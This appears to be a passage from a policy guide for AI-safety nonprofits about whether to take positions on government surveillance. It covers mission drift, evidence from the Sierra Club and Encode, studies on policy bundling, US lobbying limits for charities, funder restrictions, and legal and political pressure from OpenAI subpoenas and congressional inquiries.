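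A group can become a privacy organization without its board ever voting for that, because ending an established anti-surveillance program would mean laying off a colleague, giving a funder bad news and disappointing allies. Even a new director who thinks the program was a mistake may decide that ending it would do more harm than keeping it.

A group can stop anywhere along this path, but stopping early is much easier. Declining the second letter takes one awkward email. The hire and the grant need the closest attention because they turn a position into a commitment.

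Drift is a problem because a group's mission changes without anyone deciding to change it. A board that concludes, after debate, that the old mission was too narrow or wrong should be free to change it.

### The case for a single issue

Some people in the field would avoid the problem by keeping to one subject. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book in 2025 calling for a halt to superintelligence. On its companion website, If Anyone Builds It, *Keep the Coalition Large* responds to readers who want a simpler, broader campaign against AI in general. It argues that a ban on superintelligence needs supporters who disagree about AI art, drone warfare and AI in schools, and that the coalition will not survive if people must agree on a long list of other questions before joining. It compares this to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow each saw the other as a terrible threat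 but treated nuclear war as a separate danger and cooperated on a hotline and on nonproliferation.

MIRI's rule is against packaging issues together, and on the same page it urges people who care about other AI issues to work on them. A frontier-risk group can therefore sign a separate letter on Section 702 without breaking the rule, because nobody has to agree with it about warrants to support a treaty on superintelligence. A joint statement that demanded both would break it. The Future of Life Institute's declaration, with its 33 principles, is closer to the kind of list MIRI warns against, although signers had to agree only with its spirit.

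*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from before the 2026 midterms, proposes a stricter rule. It gives the example of an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting the Earth, but who constantly posts about zoning reform between television appearances. People would start to doubt the asteroid. The essay accepts that AI safety is political, but separates "load-bearing" politics, such as licensing and treaties, from "hobby" politics, such as opinions on immigration or housing. It argues that every hobby opinion makes the whole movement somewhat less credible to people who don't already agree.

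Surveillance appears in neither category. The author counts preventing humanity's complete disempowerment among the movement's central aims, so a board that thinks surveillance could help make tyranny permanent can call limits on it essential to its mission. A board that worries only about losing control of AI would call them a side issue. The distinction helps a board reject a letter on deportation, but to decide on one about data purchases, the board must first settle what its mission is.

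The essay's main evidence is climate change, which became a partisan issue in the United States despite its universal appeal. The author blames fossil fuel companies for spending heavily to make it look left-wing, and activists for confirming that impression by taking up every other progressive cause. But the essay doesn't show how much the activists contributed. If the companies would have succeeded anyway, staying silent on other causes would have gained the activists little.

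Several commenters disagreed:

- One pointed to Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, who posts about climate almost daily among many other subjects. His other interests do not make the commenter doubt that he means what he says about climate. The author replied that Stallman is a poor communicator who has repeatedly damaged his own causes.
- Another thought that AI safety had missed a chance by keeping away from the left. People with a left-wing suspicion of commercial motives might not have gone to work for the companies now racing to build powerful AI.
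- A third said that many people in AI safety see these causes as one problem with a common root.

The third comment is the most awkward for a board, because members who hold that view will see each new position as part of the original cause and won't notice that they are adding a second one. The broader alliances that some people in the field favor have the same weakness.

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* explains why a group might be unable to turn back. He thinks people join movements for vague ideas and specific demands, and judge success by the demands. If leaders change a demand, members feel betrayed and may split off. AI safety needs to change its demands often because the technology keeps changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would have an unworkable demand today. Road-safety campaigners can cite deaths to justify moving from seat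 belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure extinction risk that way. Leicht expects neighboring causes with more popular appeal, such as hostility to technology companies, to take over any movement that safety advocates build.

Leicht's argument applies best to organizations that depend on members or volunteers, such as PauseAI. A group with professional staff and a board, like the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, can drop a demand quickly. The danger for such a group is its dependence on funders and its own employees. Leicht would prefer narrow organizations that speak for particular constituencies. He gives Encode as an example, though its history doesn't fit that description neatly.

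### What happened at the Sierra Club

Critics of broad agendas can cite the Sierra Club, an American environmental organization more than 130 years old, as a warning. In *Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*, a *New York Times* article, Fahrenthold and Brown (2025) reported that when donations were plentiful during Trump's first term, the club's leaders took up racial justice, labor rights, gay rights and immigrant rights. In June 2025 a group of managers wrote to the leadership that the club was "in a downward spiral". Later that year the board fired its executive director, Ben Jealous. The reporters describe the club as too busy with internal conflict to resist the second Trump administration's support for coal and its cancellation of wind farms.

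Legal Planet's *What the Hell Happened to the Sierra Club* (2025), a post on an environmental-law blog, blames the club's leaders and suggests that they may have fatally damaged it. The staff cuts had started by 2023, when a New Jersey delegate to the club's national council told members that the club had reassigned many national staff that summer and cut some for financial reasons (Testa, 2023).

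The club disputes much of this. In *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage*, Blackford (2025) called the article a "hit piece" and answered it point by point.

She writes that the club raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017. A capital campaign caused the 2019 peak, and accounting rules made the club record multi-year gifts all at once, so later years look worse than they were. This is a fair objection to a chart that starts from the peak. But US prices rose by more than a quarter between 2017 and 2024, so the extra $20 million is an increase after inflation only if the club raised less than roughly $70 million in 2017.

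Blackford counts 3.38 million members and supporters, including active email lists. She says comparisons with earlier years are difficult because the club has changed how it counts. That is a good reason to distrust any single figure for the decline, but it also means nobody can use her figure to show that there was no decline.

She denies that the club ever had 108 people working only on equity, and says it asked all its staff to think about how they serve Americans of every kind.

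Blackford also rejects the diagnosis. She thinks environmental groups win only as part of a broad movement, and that work on justice is part of how the club pursues its unchanged mission. The club had a separate problem with its internal complaints system, which it has since replaced with a policy focused on harassment and discrimination. Badly handled complaints could cause a lot of internal conflict even in an organization that took positions only on forests.

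The case is therefore weak evidence that taking up other causes ruins an organization. To isolate that effect, somebody would have to compare the club with environmental groups that kept a narrow agenda through the same years, because donors' enthusiasm may have faded for all of them. The case is better evidence that a surge of donations can tempt a group to pay for new commitments that outlast the money. A frontier-risk group that receives a large gift after a frightening AI incident would face the same temptation.

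Blackford mentions parents who keep their children away from public parks because immigration agents may be there, an example that shows how easily a group's mission can expand. The link between parks and immigration enforcement is real, but almost any two subjects can be linked in as few steps.

### How Encode changed its subject

Encode moved in the other direction, from present harms toward frontier risk. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with software that estimates a defendant's risk. The software was not known to use AI. *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI* (Metz, CNN, 2021) reports that Revanur and 15 other teenagers held town halls, wrote articles and called voters, and that the measure failed.

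Revanur then decided that the ballot measure was part of a larger problem. Within a year the group, then called Encode Justice, had about 250 volunteers in more than 35 states and 25 countries. It campaigned against facial recognition in schools with the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, spoke at a hearing in Minneapolis before the city banned its police from using the technology, and gave presentations on AI in policing, health care and climate change. Its early agenda widened quickly, as the single-issue writers would predict.

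Revanur told 80,000 Hours that she had assumed the main danger was unreliable AI that people trusted too much. Friends failed to persuade her that much more capable systems were coming, but using ChatGPT every day in her first year of college changed her mind. Encode has since cosponsored SB 53, the California law that makes frontier AI companies publish their safety protocols, and lists among its work a provision in the fiscal 2025 defense bill on keeping a human in charge of nuclear launches. It has not become a single-issue group, though. According to *School District Brief*, Revanur also worked on sexual deepfakes of students.

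Someone who joined in 2021 to keep facial recognition out of schools could fairly call this drift. But Revanur can say when and why she changed her mind, and her reason was evidence about AI. She does not mention an ally's request or a funder's preference in her account.

The change was probably easier because Encode had little to lose. Its grants in 2021 included one of $5,000, and its leaders were unpaid students. Encode also gave up its large volunteer network. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that it was hard to turn the volunteers' energy into political results, and that she did not want to claim to speak for people whose views on AI varied so much. This fits Leicht's argument fairly well, since Encode moved quickly to a new subject but did not bring a mass membership with it.

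Encode's history also makes it a poor precedent for other frontier-risk groups. When it signed the March letter on Section 702, it was returning to a subject close to its first campaigns, whereas a group that began with technical research on AI alignment would be new to the subject.

### Research on wider agendas

*Niche Activism* (Levitsky 2007) describes movements whose organizations each specialize in an issue or in a task such as lawsuits, lobbying or protest. They rely on one another's skills, so no group has to do everything. *The Risk of Occupying a Broad Niche for Environmental Social Movement Organizations* (Olzak and Johnson 2018) looks instead at groups with a broad focus, such as the Sierra Club.

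Voters do not always prefer a narrow agenda, however. Supporters of a Green New Deal wanted to combine climate policy with jobs, housing and health care. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) tested this approach on 2,476 Americans in the summer of 2019. Participants chose between pairs of policy packages whose contents varied at random, including the social program, the economic program, the cost to households and the party of the sponsors. This let the researchers calculate how much each item changed the chance that people would pick a package.

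Most additions raised support. Affordable housing raised it by 11 percentage points, a $15 minimum wage by 9 and a job guarantee by 12, with no clear loss among Republicans. Government health insurance and free college tuition raised overall support by 7 and 8 points but lowered it among Republicans. Under the single-issue rule, none of these additions should have helped, so the rule does not hold everywhere.

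*Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (Marshall, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from 2,521 Americans in 2021. One group rated four climate policies on their own, and four other groups rated the same policies with an addition. No addition raised support. Infrastructure and economic redistribution made no clear difference. Social justice measures, such as a commission to monitor effects on minorities, lowered support by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, because conservatives' support fell and liberals' did not rise. A pause on new environmental regulations, which the researchers included to attract conservatives, lowered support by 0.08, because liberals' support fell and no other group's rose.

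The two studies asked different questions and added different economic policies. Bergquist and colleagues made people choose between packages, which shows which one they prefer but not how many would support either. Marshall and colleagues measured support directly. In UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations*, co-author Matt Burgess suggests that economic redistribution appeals to more people than social justice policies do, because the average American is economically liberal and socially conservative. Marshall and colleagues say their findings are not advice against combining policies.

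The two studies suggest that the effect depends on what a campaigner adds. Adding something one side dislikes can lose support without winning any from the other side, which is a reason to keep immigration enforcement out of any statement on frontier AI. A ban on data purchases has sponsors in both parties, so it is less likely to lose support, though nobody has tested this. Neither study covers surveillance or what happens to an organization that takes two positions in separate letters.

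### Four safeguards

The board should write a one-page scope that lists which surveillance questions the group will address. It could read, "We take positions on government surveillance only where advanced AI greatly increases what an agency can learn, and only on rules that apply to every federal agency." The ban on data purchases in the March letter fits this scope, but the January letter about ICE's budget does not. The warrant rule is a doubtful case, since an official can read an American's messages without AI. It is better for the board to discover such doubts while writing the scope than two days before a deadline.

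The scope should also limit the group's role. Blackford describes the Sierra Club as choosing when to lead, when to support and when to act in solidarity. A group working on catastrophic AI risk could decide to support campaigns against surveillance but never lead them.

Encode has something similar for individual bills. Revanur says it keeps "bright lines" about what it will support. When partners ask it to back a child-safety bill, its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, checks how the bill would affect free speech. Giving one person that job is sensible because someone then has a duty to raise objections to a partner's request.

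A group can cap the staff time it spends on surveillance. Ten people work about 18,000 hours a year, so a 2 percent cap would allow 360 hours, enough for a 300-hour technical brief and six signatures at 10 hours each. The cap should include the director's time and any meeting with a legislator's office where surveillance is on the agenda. When the hours run out, the group declines further requests until the next year. It should also avoid hiring a permanent employee to work on surveillance. A six-month contract, or a lawyer on loan from a civil-liberties group, would provide the expertise without creating a job that the group later has to defend.

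A group could spend 2 percent of its time campaigning against surveillance and still become famous for it after one dramatic story. As well as hours, the director should therefore track how often journalists call about surveillance and how often they call about frontier AI.

Each position the group takes should expire unless the board votes to renew it. A position on Section 702 could end when Congress next renews the law or at the end of 2027, whichever comes first. Whoever wants to continue then has to make the case, and whoever wants to stop doesn't have to offend the group's allies by proposing it.

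The director should write a refusal for letters outside the group's mission before anybody asks, because a prompt no is more useful to an organizer than a week of hesitation. It can be short: "We only sign letters on how AI changes surveillance, and this one is outside that. EPIC may be able to help, and our engineer would be glad to check any claims about AI." Levitsky's account of specialists who rely on one another is a good reason not to feel embarrassed about refusing.

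The rule is hardest to apply, and matters most, when a partner has just done the group a favor. The board can allow an exception if two-thirds of its members agree and the reason is recorded in the minutes. If it makes more than one exception in a year, the scope probably no longer describes what the members want, and they should rewrite it at a meeting where they don't also have to decide on a letter.

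## Checking what the law and the funders allow

US tax law rarely stops a charity from signing a letter about surveillance, because it limits spending on lobbying and a signature costs little. A clause in a grant agreement, or worry about how a funder or the government would react, is more likely to hold a board back. These constraints are easy to confuse in a meeting, but a charity that breaks the law can lose its tax exemption, while disappointing a funder may lead only to an awkward conversation.

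### What counts as lobbying

Section 4911 of the tax code (govinfo, *Internal Revenue Code*) covers two kinds of lobbying. In direct lobbying, a group tries to influence legislation by communicating with legislators, their staff or other officials who help write it. In grassroots lobbying, the group tries to do so by changing public opinion. Under IRS regulations, a message generally counts as direct lobbying only if it takes a view on specific legislation, and as grassroots lobbying only if it also urges people to act, for example by calling a senator.

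"Legislation" means bills, resolutions and similar items in Congress, state legislatures and local councils, as well as ballot measures. It does not include agencies' own rules or actions by courts. The table applies these definitions to the kinds of work on surveillance that frontier-risk groups have done or might do.

| Act | Lobbying? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Congress not to renew Section 702 without a ban on data purchases | Yes, direct | It takes a view on specific legislation |
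| Asking a committee to call the defense secretary to testify | Generally no | A hearing does not pass, amend or defeat a bill |
| Asking Congress to require regular Pentagon reports on AI | Yes, if a new law would impose the requirement | It is a legislative proposal |
| Asking the public to call senators about a bill | Yes, grassroots | It urges people to influence legislation |
| Asking an agency to stop using a facial recognition app | Generally no | The agency can do this without legislation |
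| Filing a brief in a lawsuit | Generally no | A court does not legislate |
| Publishing a full and fair analysis of what AI can infer from location data | No | The law exempts nonpartisan analysis |

The February letter from the Alliance for Secure AI and its two partners made three demands. Two of them, for testimony and documents, were ordinary oversight requests. A careful lawyer would count the third, for regular Pentagon reports, as lobbying if the signers expected Congress to pass a law requiring them.

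Vaguer letters are harder to classify. In July 2026 four frontier-risk groups, including the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI, signed a letter that Public Citizen published. Its closing appeal urged Congress to "establish the safeguards" for American leadership in AI but did not name a bill. If a letter contains no specific proposal, a charity has a fair argument that signing it is not lobbying. Recording the staff time as lobbying anyway has almost no downside.

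Private help can be lobbying too. The law exempts technical advice to a committee or other governmental body that has asked for it in writing. A phone call from one senator's aide is not such a request. An engineer who explains to the aide how a language model works is not lobbying, but she may be if she says the senator should support a particular warrant amendment. A group that helps privately to avoid publicity still has to record the hours its staff spend lobbying.

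A nonpartisan analysis may reach a conclusion, as long as it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves. But if the group then attaches the analysis to an appeal for readers to call Congress, some of the cost of writing it may count as grassroots lobbying. The technical brief discussed earlier would therefore be safest published separately from any such appeal.

### How much a charity may spend

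One of two tests limits how much a charity can lobby. By default, lobbying cannot be a "substantial part" of what the charity does, a standard that the law firm Venable's *Lobbying* (2026) calls vague. The IRS looks at all the circumstances, including work by volunteers. Most charities can instead make the 501(h) election, which replaces that judgment with a limit on lobbying spending, but churches and private foundations cannot.

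The larger a charity is, the smaller the share of its spending that can go to lobbying. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity may spend 20 percent of its first $500,000 of qualifying spending on lobbying, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the $500,000 after that and 5 percent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. Qualifying spending is roughly everything the charity spends on its charitable purposes, including administration and lobbying, but not the costs of a separate fundraising unit. Grassroots lobbying may use at most a quarter of the lobbying limit.

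A charity with $5 million of qualifying spending may spend up to $400,000 on lobbying, of which up to $100,000 may be grassroots. The $400,000 limit is the sum of $225,000 for the first $1.5 million of qualifying spending and $175,000 for the remaining $3.5 million, which is counted at 5 percent.

| Qualifying spending | Lobbying limit | Grassroots limit | Lobbying limit as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
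| $500,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | 20% |
| $1.5 million | $225,000 | $56,250 | 15% |
| $5 million | $400,000 | $100,000 | 8% |
| $17 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 5.9% |
| $50 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 2% |

Signing a letter uses very little of the lobbying limit. Suppose a charity has ten staff and spends $2 million a year, which lets it spend up to $250,000 on lobbying. Its staff work about 18,000 hours a year, and each hour costs about $111 with overheads. Signing a letter takes 10 hours and uses about $1,100 of the limit. Even 360 hours of lobbying on surveillance, the full yearly cap suggested earlier, would use $40,000, or 16 percent. The limit matters more if the group is already lobbying hard for AI legislation, because both subjects count toward it.

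Grassroots campaigns reach their limit sooner. If the $5 million charity spends $300,000 on lobbying, it is well within the overall limit. But if half of that pays for asking the public to call Congress, it exceeds the grassroots limit by $50,000. The tax is 25 percent of the excess, or $12,500. When a charity exceeds both limits, the tax applies to the larger excess.

A charity can exceed its lobbying limit in one year without losing its exemption. In an example from the regulations that FindLaw reproduces, an organization with $400,000 of qualifying spending has a lobbying limit of $80,000 but spends $100,000, so it would owe $5,000 for that year. It would lose its exemption only if its lobbying averaged more than 150 percent of the limit, usually over four years. Under the default test, a charity that loses its exemption for too much lobbying owes 5 percent of that year's lobbying spending,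 and the IRS can charge another 5 percent to managers who agreed to the spending knowing that the charity would probably lose its exemption.

Most small frontier-risk charities should make the election if they lobby at all. They can file the one-page Form 5768 at any time during the tax year, and the election stays in force until they revoke it. The test counts only money, so letters that unpaid volunteers write do not count toward the limit. A charity that spends tens of millions of dollars may reasonably prefer the default test, since the $1 million cap could be a very small part of its budget.

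If one charity's board can control another's decisions on legislation, the IRS treats the two as a single organization when it applies the lobbying limits, so splitting a charity in this way does not double its allowance.

### Elections

A 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose a candidate for public office, however little it spends. It can tell Congress that Section 702 needs a warrant rule and say which members voted against one, but it cannot ask voters to remove those members. Praising or criticizing an incumbent who is running becomes riskier as an election approaches, because readers may take it as advice on how to vote.

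The ban does not stop a charity from writing to only one party. The 80 groups that wrote to Democratic leaders in November 2026 were asking them to legislate, which is lobbying. A director who objects to such a letter because it goes to one party is worried about partisan exposure, and she should say so instead of telling the board that charities cannot sign.

### Pairing a charity with an advocacy organization

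A 501(c)(4) can lobby freely and do some election work, as long as election work is not its primary activity. But its donors get no tax deduction, and private foundations find it harder to support than a charity. Many groups therefore run a 501(c)(3) for research and education and a 501(c)(4) for lobbying, as the Center for AI Safety does with its Action Fund.

The charity and its sister organization can share staff and an office if they keep separate accounts and each pays its own share. The charity must not subsidize its sister's election work. If the charity gives its sister a grant, it has to restrict the money to charitable purposes, and any part the sister is allowed to spend on lobbying counts against the charity's limit.

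A charity and its affiliated 501(c)(4) can choose which of them signs a surveillance letter. Demand Progress signed the March letter on Section 702 under its own name and the September letter on frontier AI as Demand Progress Action. If the 501(c)(4) signs, the charity keeps its lobbying allowance for other work. But few congressional aides will notice the difference, so the choice does little to protect the charity's reputation.

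### What a private foundation may fund

A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one person, family or company, owes a tax on any money it spends on lobbying, with no allowance comparable to a charity's. It can still support charities that lobby, under rules that date from the IRS's *Treasury Decision 8308* (1990), which covered both foundations and charities.

A foundation can give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the money for lobbying. It can also fund a project that includes some lobbying, up to the cost of the project's non-lobbying work. If a group plans a $200,000 project on AI and purchased data, with $170,000 for research and $30,000 for promoting a bill, one foundation can give up to $170,000. The group has to find the remaining $30,000 elsewhere, perhaps from individual donors.

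Wealthy people often give through several legal entities. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, combines a foundation with a company that can make grants and investments. A grantee has to check which entity signed the agreement, because the same program officer may be able to fund lobbying through one but not the other.

A public charity that makes grants, such as the Future of Life Institute, has more freedom than a private foundation. It may earmark a grant for lobbying, but the grant then counts against the charity's own lobbying limit.

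### British charities

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, lets a charity campaign to change the law if this furthers its charitable purposes. The law sets no sliding scale for how much a charity may spend on this, but political activity can't be all the charity does, and a charity may never support a party or candidate. An organization that exists to change the law cannot be a charity. A court applied that rule in 1981 to a trust that Amnesty International had set up.

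A British charity for research on AI risk could therefore support a change to surveillance law if its trustees can explain how the change serves that research purpose. This is close to the one-sentence test suggested for the mission. A campaign group set up as an ordinary nonprofit company does not have to follow the Commission's rules, but its donors do not get the tax relief available on gifts to charities. Election law applies to charities and other campaigners, so a British group should take advice before it spends heavily in the months before a general election.

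### What funders pay for

A restricted grant pays for a particular project, and a group that spends the money on something else breaks the agreement. For example, a group with a restricted grant for testing AI models cannot use it to pay for time spent on a letter against surveillance, though it can still sign the letter if other money covers the time. General support lets the group decide how to use the money within its charitable purposes.

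Some grant agreements restrict lobbying more than the law does. A foundation must avoid earmarking money for lobbying, but a cautious lawyer may write that the grantee shall not use any of the money to lobby. A group whose entire budget came with that clause could not spend even 10 hours on adding its signature. It should ask the foundation to say instead only that the grant is not earmarked for lobbying, which is all the tax rules require for general support.

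The main funders differ in how close surveillance is to their stated interests:

- **Coefficient Giving**, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has concentrated its AI grants on technical safety research, governance and training people for the field. A campaign on Section 702 fits none of these closely.
- **The Survival and Flourishing Fund**, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, supports work on humanity's long-term survival and flourishing. In 2025 it ran separate tracks for freedom and fairness beside its main grant round, so a proposal on AI and state surveillance would have had an obvious place to go.
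- **Omidyar Network** funds work on how technology affects society, including digital rights. Surveillance is closer to its ordinary interests than to Coefficient Giving's.
- **The Future of Life Institute** offered up to $4 million in 2024 for projects on how to prevent AI from concentrating power. It also signed the March letter on Section 702, so it is unlikely to object to a grantee who does the same.

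A funder's stated priorities don't show whether it would object to what a grantee does with money from other sources. A director can find out by asking the program officer in writing whether the grant agreement restricts public positions and whether taking a position on surveillance would affect renewal. If the officer replies that the foundation leaves such choices to its grantees, that removes a worry that might otherwise influence the board for years.

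That worry is stronger when a group depends on one funder. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research is funded by Coefficient Giving and runs on a $36 million grant. A group in that position may drop an idea because it imagines that the funder would disapprove. Stan also reports that a further $40 billion a year in funding depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. If that money arrives, some groups may be able to rely less on any one donor, but the new donors' wealth may come from companies that the groups are supposed to scrutinize.

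Critics also read grants as evidence of control. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, cites Encode AI's funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute as a sign of coordination. Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute both signed the March letter, so a suspicious reader might count their two signatures as one. The Congressional Research Service (2010) explains that charities must report their substantial donors to the IRS but that the public generally cannot see the names. A group that publishes its funders anyway can better answer this kind of accusation.

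### Subpoenas from OpenAI

The clearest recent case of legal pressure on frontier-risk groups came from a company, OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its move toward a for-profit structure. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, and that they described the subpoenas as too broad and intended to intimidate.

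Encode was one of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports the defense given by Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive. He said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that OpenAI was not suing Encode and that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena is normal. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said more bluntly that the groups kept dodging "who is really funding them".

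A company in a lawsuit is entitled to ask whether its opponent pays the people who support him. But OpenAI also demanded that The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, hand over its communications with journalists and lawmakers, which goes well beyond the question of funding. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, says in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* that it had never spoken with Musk or taken his money, and would have said so if OpenAI had asked. He also says that insurers refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena, though no insurer confirms this in the article.

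Even a subpoena that leads nowhere takes up time. Thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #15* quotes one of Encode's then three staff members, who called the episode the most stressful period of their professional life.

These groups had attracted attention by criticizing a powerful AI company, which is what many frontier-risk groups exist to do, so staying out of surveillance campaigns would not have protected them. Joining a coalition does create more correspondence with outsiders, and a lawyer in an unrelated case may later demand it. A group should write its emails to organizers with that possibility in mind. Before any dispute begins, it should also adopt a policy on how long it keeps records, because deleting relevant emails after a subpoena arrives can be a crime.

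### Pressure from the government

On 25 September 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed a memorandum on domestic terrorism and organized political violence. He told the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate the networks behind such violence, including their funders. He told the Treasury to trace the money, and the IRS to make sure that no tax-exempt organization finances political violence, directly or indirectly. The memorandum associates the violence with extremism on migration, among other ideas.

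A memorandum cannot change the tax code, and asking Congress to require warrants is not violence. Federal law also bars the president and his staff from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. But an investigation can be expensive even for a group that has done nothing wrong. The memorandum's reference to migration also gives a board some reason to be more careful about accusing ICE of a "reign of terror" than about asking for limits on data brokers.

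Congressional Republicans have meanwhile pursued nonprofits that oppose data centers. In June 2026, three House chairmen wrote to the FBI and the president's science advisers about foreign campaigns to slow American AI (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts*). On 21 July, six House members asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked nonprofits in AI advocacy (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026). They also asked whether any organization that lobbies on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as a foreign agent.

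On 22 September two more chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, asked the Treasury and the IRS to examine tax-exempt groups that oppose data centers. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), a sympathetic account from a conservative site, reports that Moolenaar thinks violators should lose their exemption and may face prosecution. The inquiry centers on organizations with alleged ties to Neville Roy Singham, a wealthy American in Shanghai who funds left-wing causes. The Ways and Means Committee sent letters to lawyers for three of them in May, according to ICNL, which studies nonprofit law. RedState reports that subpoenas followed in July after the three refused to hand over documents.

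In their letter, the six House members do not name a frontier-risk group, and they criticize foreign media for opposing American data centers and export controls. The CAIS Action Fund lobbies for stricter export controls, so it agrees with them on that issue. PauseAI and ControlAI, which want to stop the most powerful systems, have more in common with the letter's targets, and both began in Europe. US law requires people who do political work at the direction of a foreign organization, including a nonprofit, to register with the Justice Department unless an exemption applies. Any group with a foreign parent should get a lawyer's written opinion on this requirement before it lobbies Congress on any issue.

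In January the chairmen will lose their committees and their subpoena power, but the Justice Department and the IRS will still answer to the administration. Democratic chairmen could subpoena groups that have worked with Trump's supporters.

The administration's allies have also attacked effective altruism. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration is casting effective altruists as the enemy. A memo that circulated in the White House in September accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families". *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (AFP, 2026) calls it a White House memo, but *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author, a Trump adviser, does not work there. The memo is political criticism, and neither article mentions an audit or a charge. Zachary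 Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that he saw the scrutiny as a chance to explain the movement.

The Justice Department has gone further and charged the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights group that tracks extremists, with wire fraud, false statements and money laundering. The center pleaded not guilty, Lybrand (2026) reports in *Southern Poverty Law Center chair put on defensive during heated congressional hearing*. Prosecutors say the center hid from its donors that it was paying informants in racist groups, and used shell companies to make the payments. The center says it did not lie to donors and that the department knew about the informants. Democrats on the committee that held the hearing called the case an attempt to silence dissent.

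Whatever the motive, the charges concern how the center raised and spent money. A group working on catastrophic AI risk cannot control whether an official dislikes its views, but it can spend restricted gifts as promised and keep its fundraising appeals consistent with its accounts.

### Separating a rule from a fear

Suppose a director tells her board, "We can't sign this letter. We're a charity, our biggest grant is from a foundation, and this isn't the time to draw attention." The board can check each of these three reasons.

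The first is a claim about the law, and a nonprofit lawyer can check it in an hour. The lawyer will usually say that the charity can sign a letter about Section 702 and should record the time spent on it. The second may be a claim about a contract, and if so, somebody should read the clause aloud. If there is no such clause, the director is guessing at the funder's preference. The board may decide to respect that preference, but it should first ask the funder what it is.

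The third is self-censorship, meaning that the group holds back although neither the law nor a funder requires it to. This can be sensible, since a group with three employees may have no money for a legal fight and shouldn't be expected to take the same risks as the ACLU. But the board should estimate the risk as it would any other cost. Suppose a lawyer thinks that answering a broad subpoena would cost $75,000, and the board thinks that signing would raise the chance of receiving one by 1 in 200. The expected cost is $375, which is less than the cost of the staff time needed to sign. That figure doesn't reflect the fact that a $75,000 bill could close a group with $50,000 in reserve. Such a group could sign after it has found insurance or a lawyer who will work for free, or leave this letter to a partner that could survive the bill.

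## Choosing between a signature, a grant, a joint statement and a campaign

The table lists eight ways for a group to act on surveillance, from the smallest commitment to the largest. The hours are estimates for the ten-person group in the earlier examples, valued at the same $111 an hour. They assume that someone on staff can read a bill and that the group already has a lawyer. A group with neither would probably take about twice as long on its first attempt.

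| Form | Staff time | Who notices | Control of the wording | Lobbying? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | 15 hours | The people in the room | Full over what staff say, none over how others use it | Only if staff support or oppose specific legislation | The group declines the next meeting |
| Signature on a large letter | 10 hours | Legislators' staff, journalists, other organizers | Almost none | Yes, if the letter asks for legislation | At once, but the name stays on the letter |
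| Small joint letter | 50 hours | The same people, who can see who wrote it | A veto over every line | Yes, if the letter asks for legislation | At once, though partners may expect another |
| Court brief | 60 hours if other lawyers write it, 300 or more if the group leads | Judges, lawyers, the specialist press | Shared with the lawyers | No | With the case |
| Technical report | 300 hours | Whoever the group sends it to | Full | No, if it is full and fair and has no appeal to call Congress | On publication, apart from corrections |
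| Grant | 60 hours, plus the money | Few people, unless somebody publishes it | None over what the grantee writes | Depends on the funder's legal form and any earmark | At the end of the term |
| Coalition seat | 150 hours a year | Everyone who deals with the coalition | One voice among many | Hours spent on legislation count | Awkwardly, because members notice a departure |
| Own campaign | 3,600 hours a year | The public, if it works | Full | Mostly yes | With layoffs and disappointed allies |

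A signature takes fewer hours than a briefing but commits the group more, because anyone can find it years later. The last two forms take the same number of hours again every year. A coalition seat takes about three hours a week, which is two-fifths of the 360 hours a year that a 2 percent cap allows. A group with that cap could not also write a technical report that year.

The campaign in the table has two full-time staff, who would cost about $400,000 a year. That is a fifth of the budget of a charity that spends $2 million, and it would exceed the charity's $250,000 lobbying limit if most of the work is lobbying.

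### Briefings, court briefs and reports

These three forms let a group contribute what its staff know about AI. A private briefing is the best choice when somebody has asked a question the group can answer, such as how reliably a model could identify a person from scattered posts. But the group may never learn what the listener did with the answer. A briefing also will not change the mind of a critic who thinks the group ignores present harms, because the critic will not hear about it.

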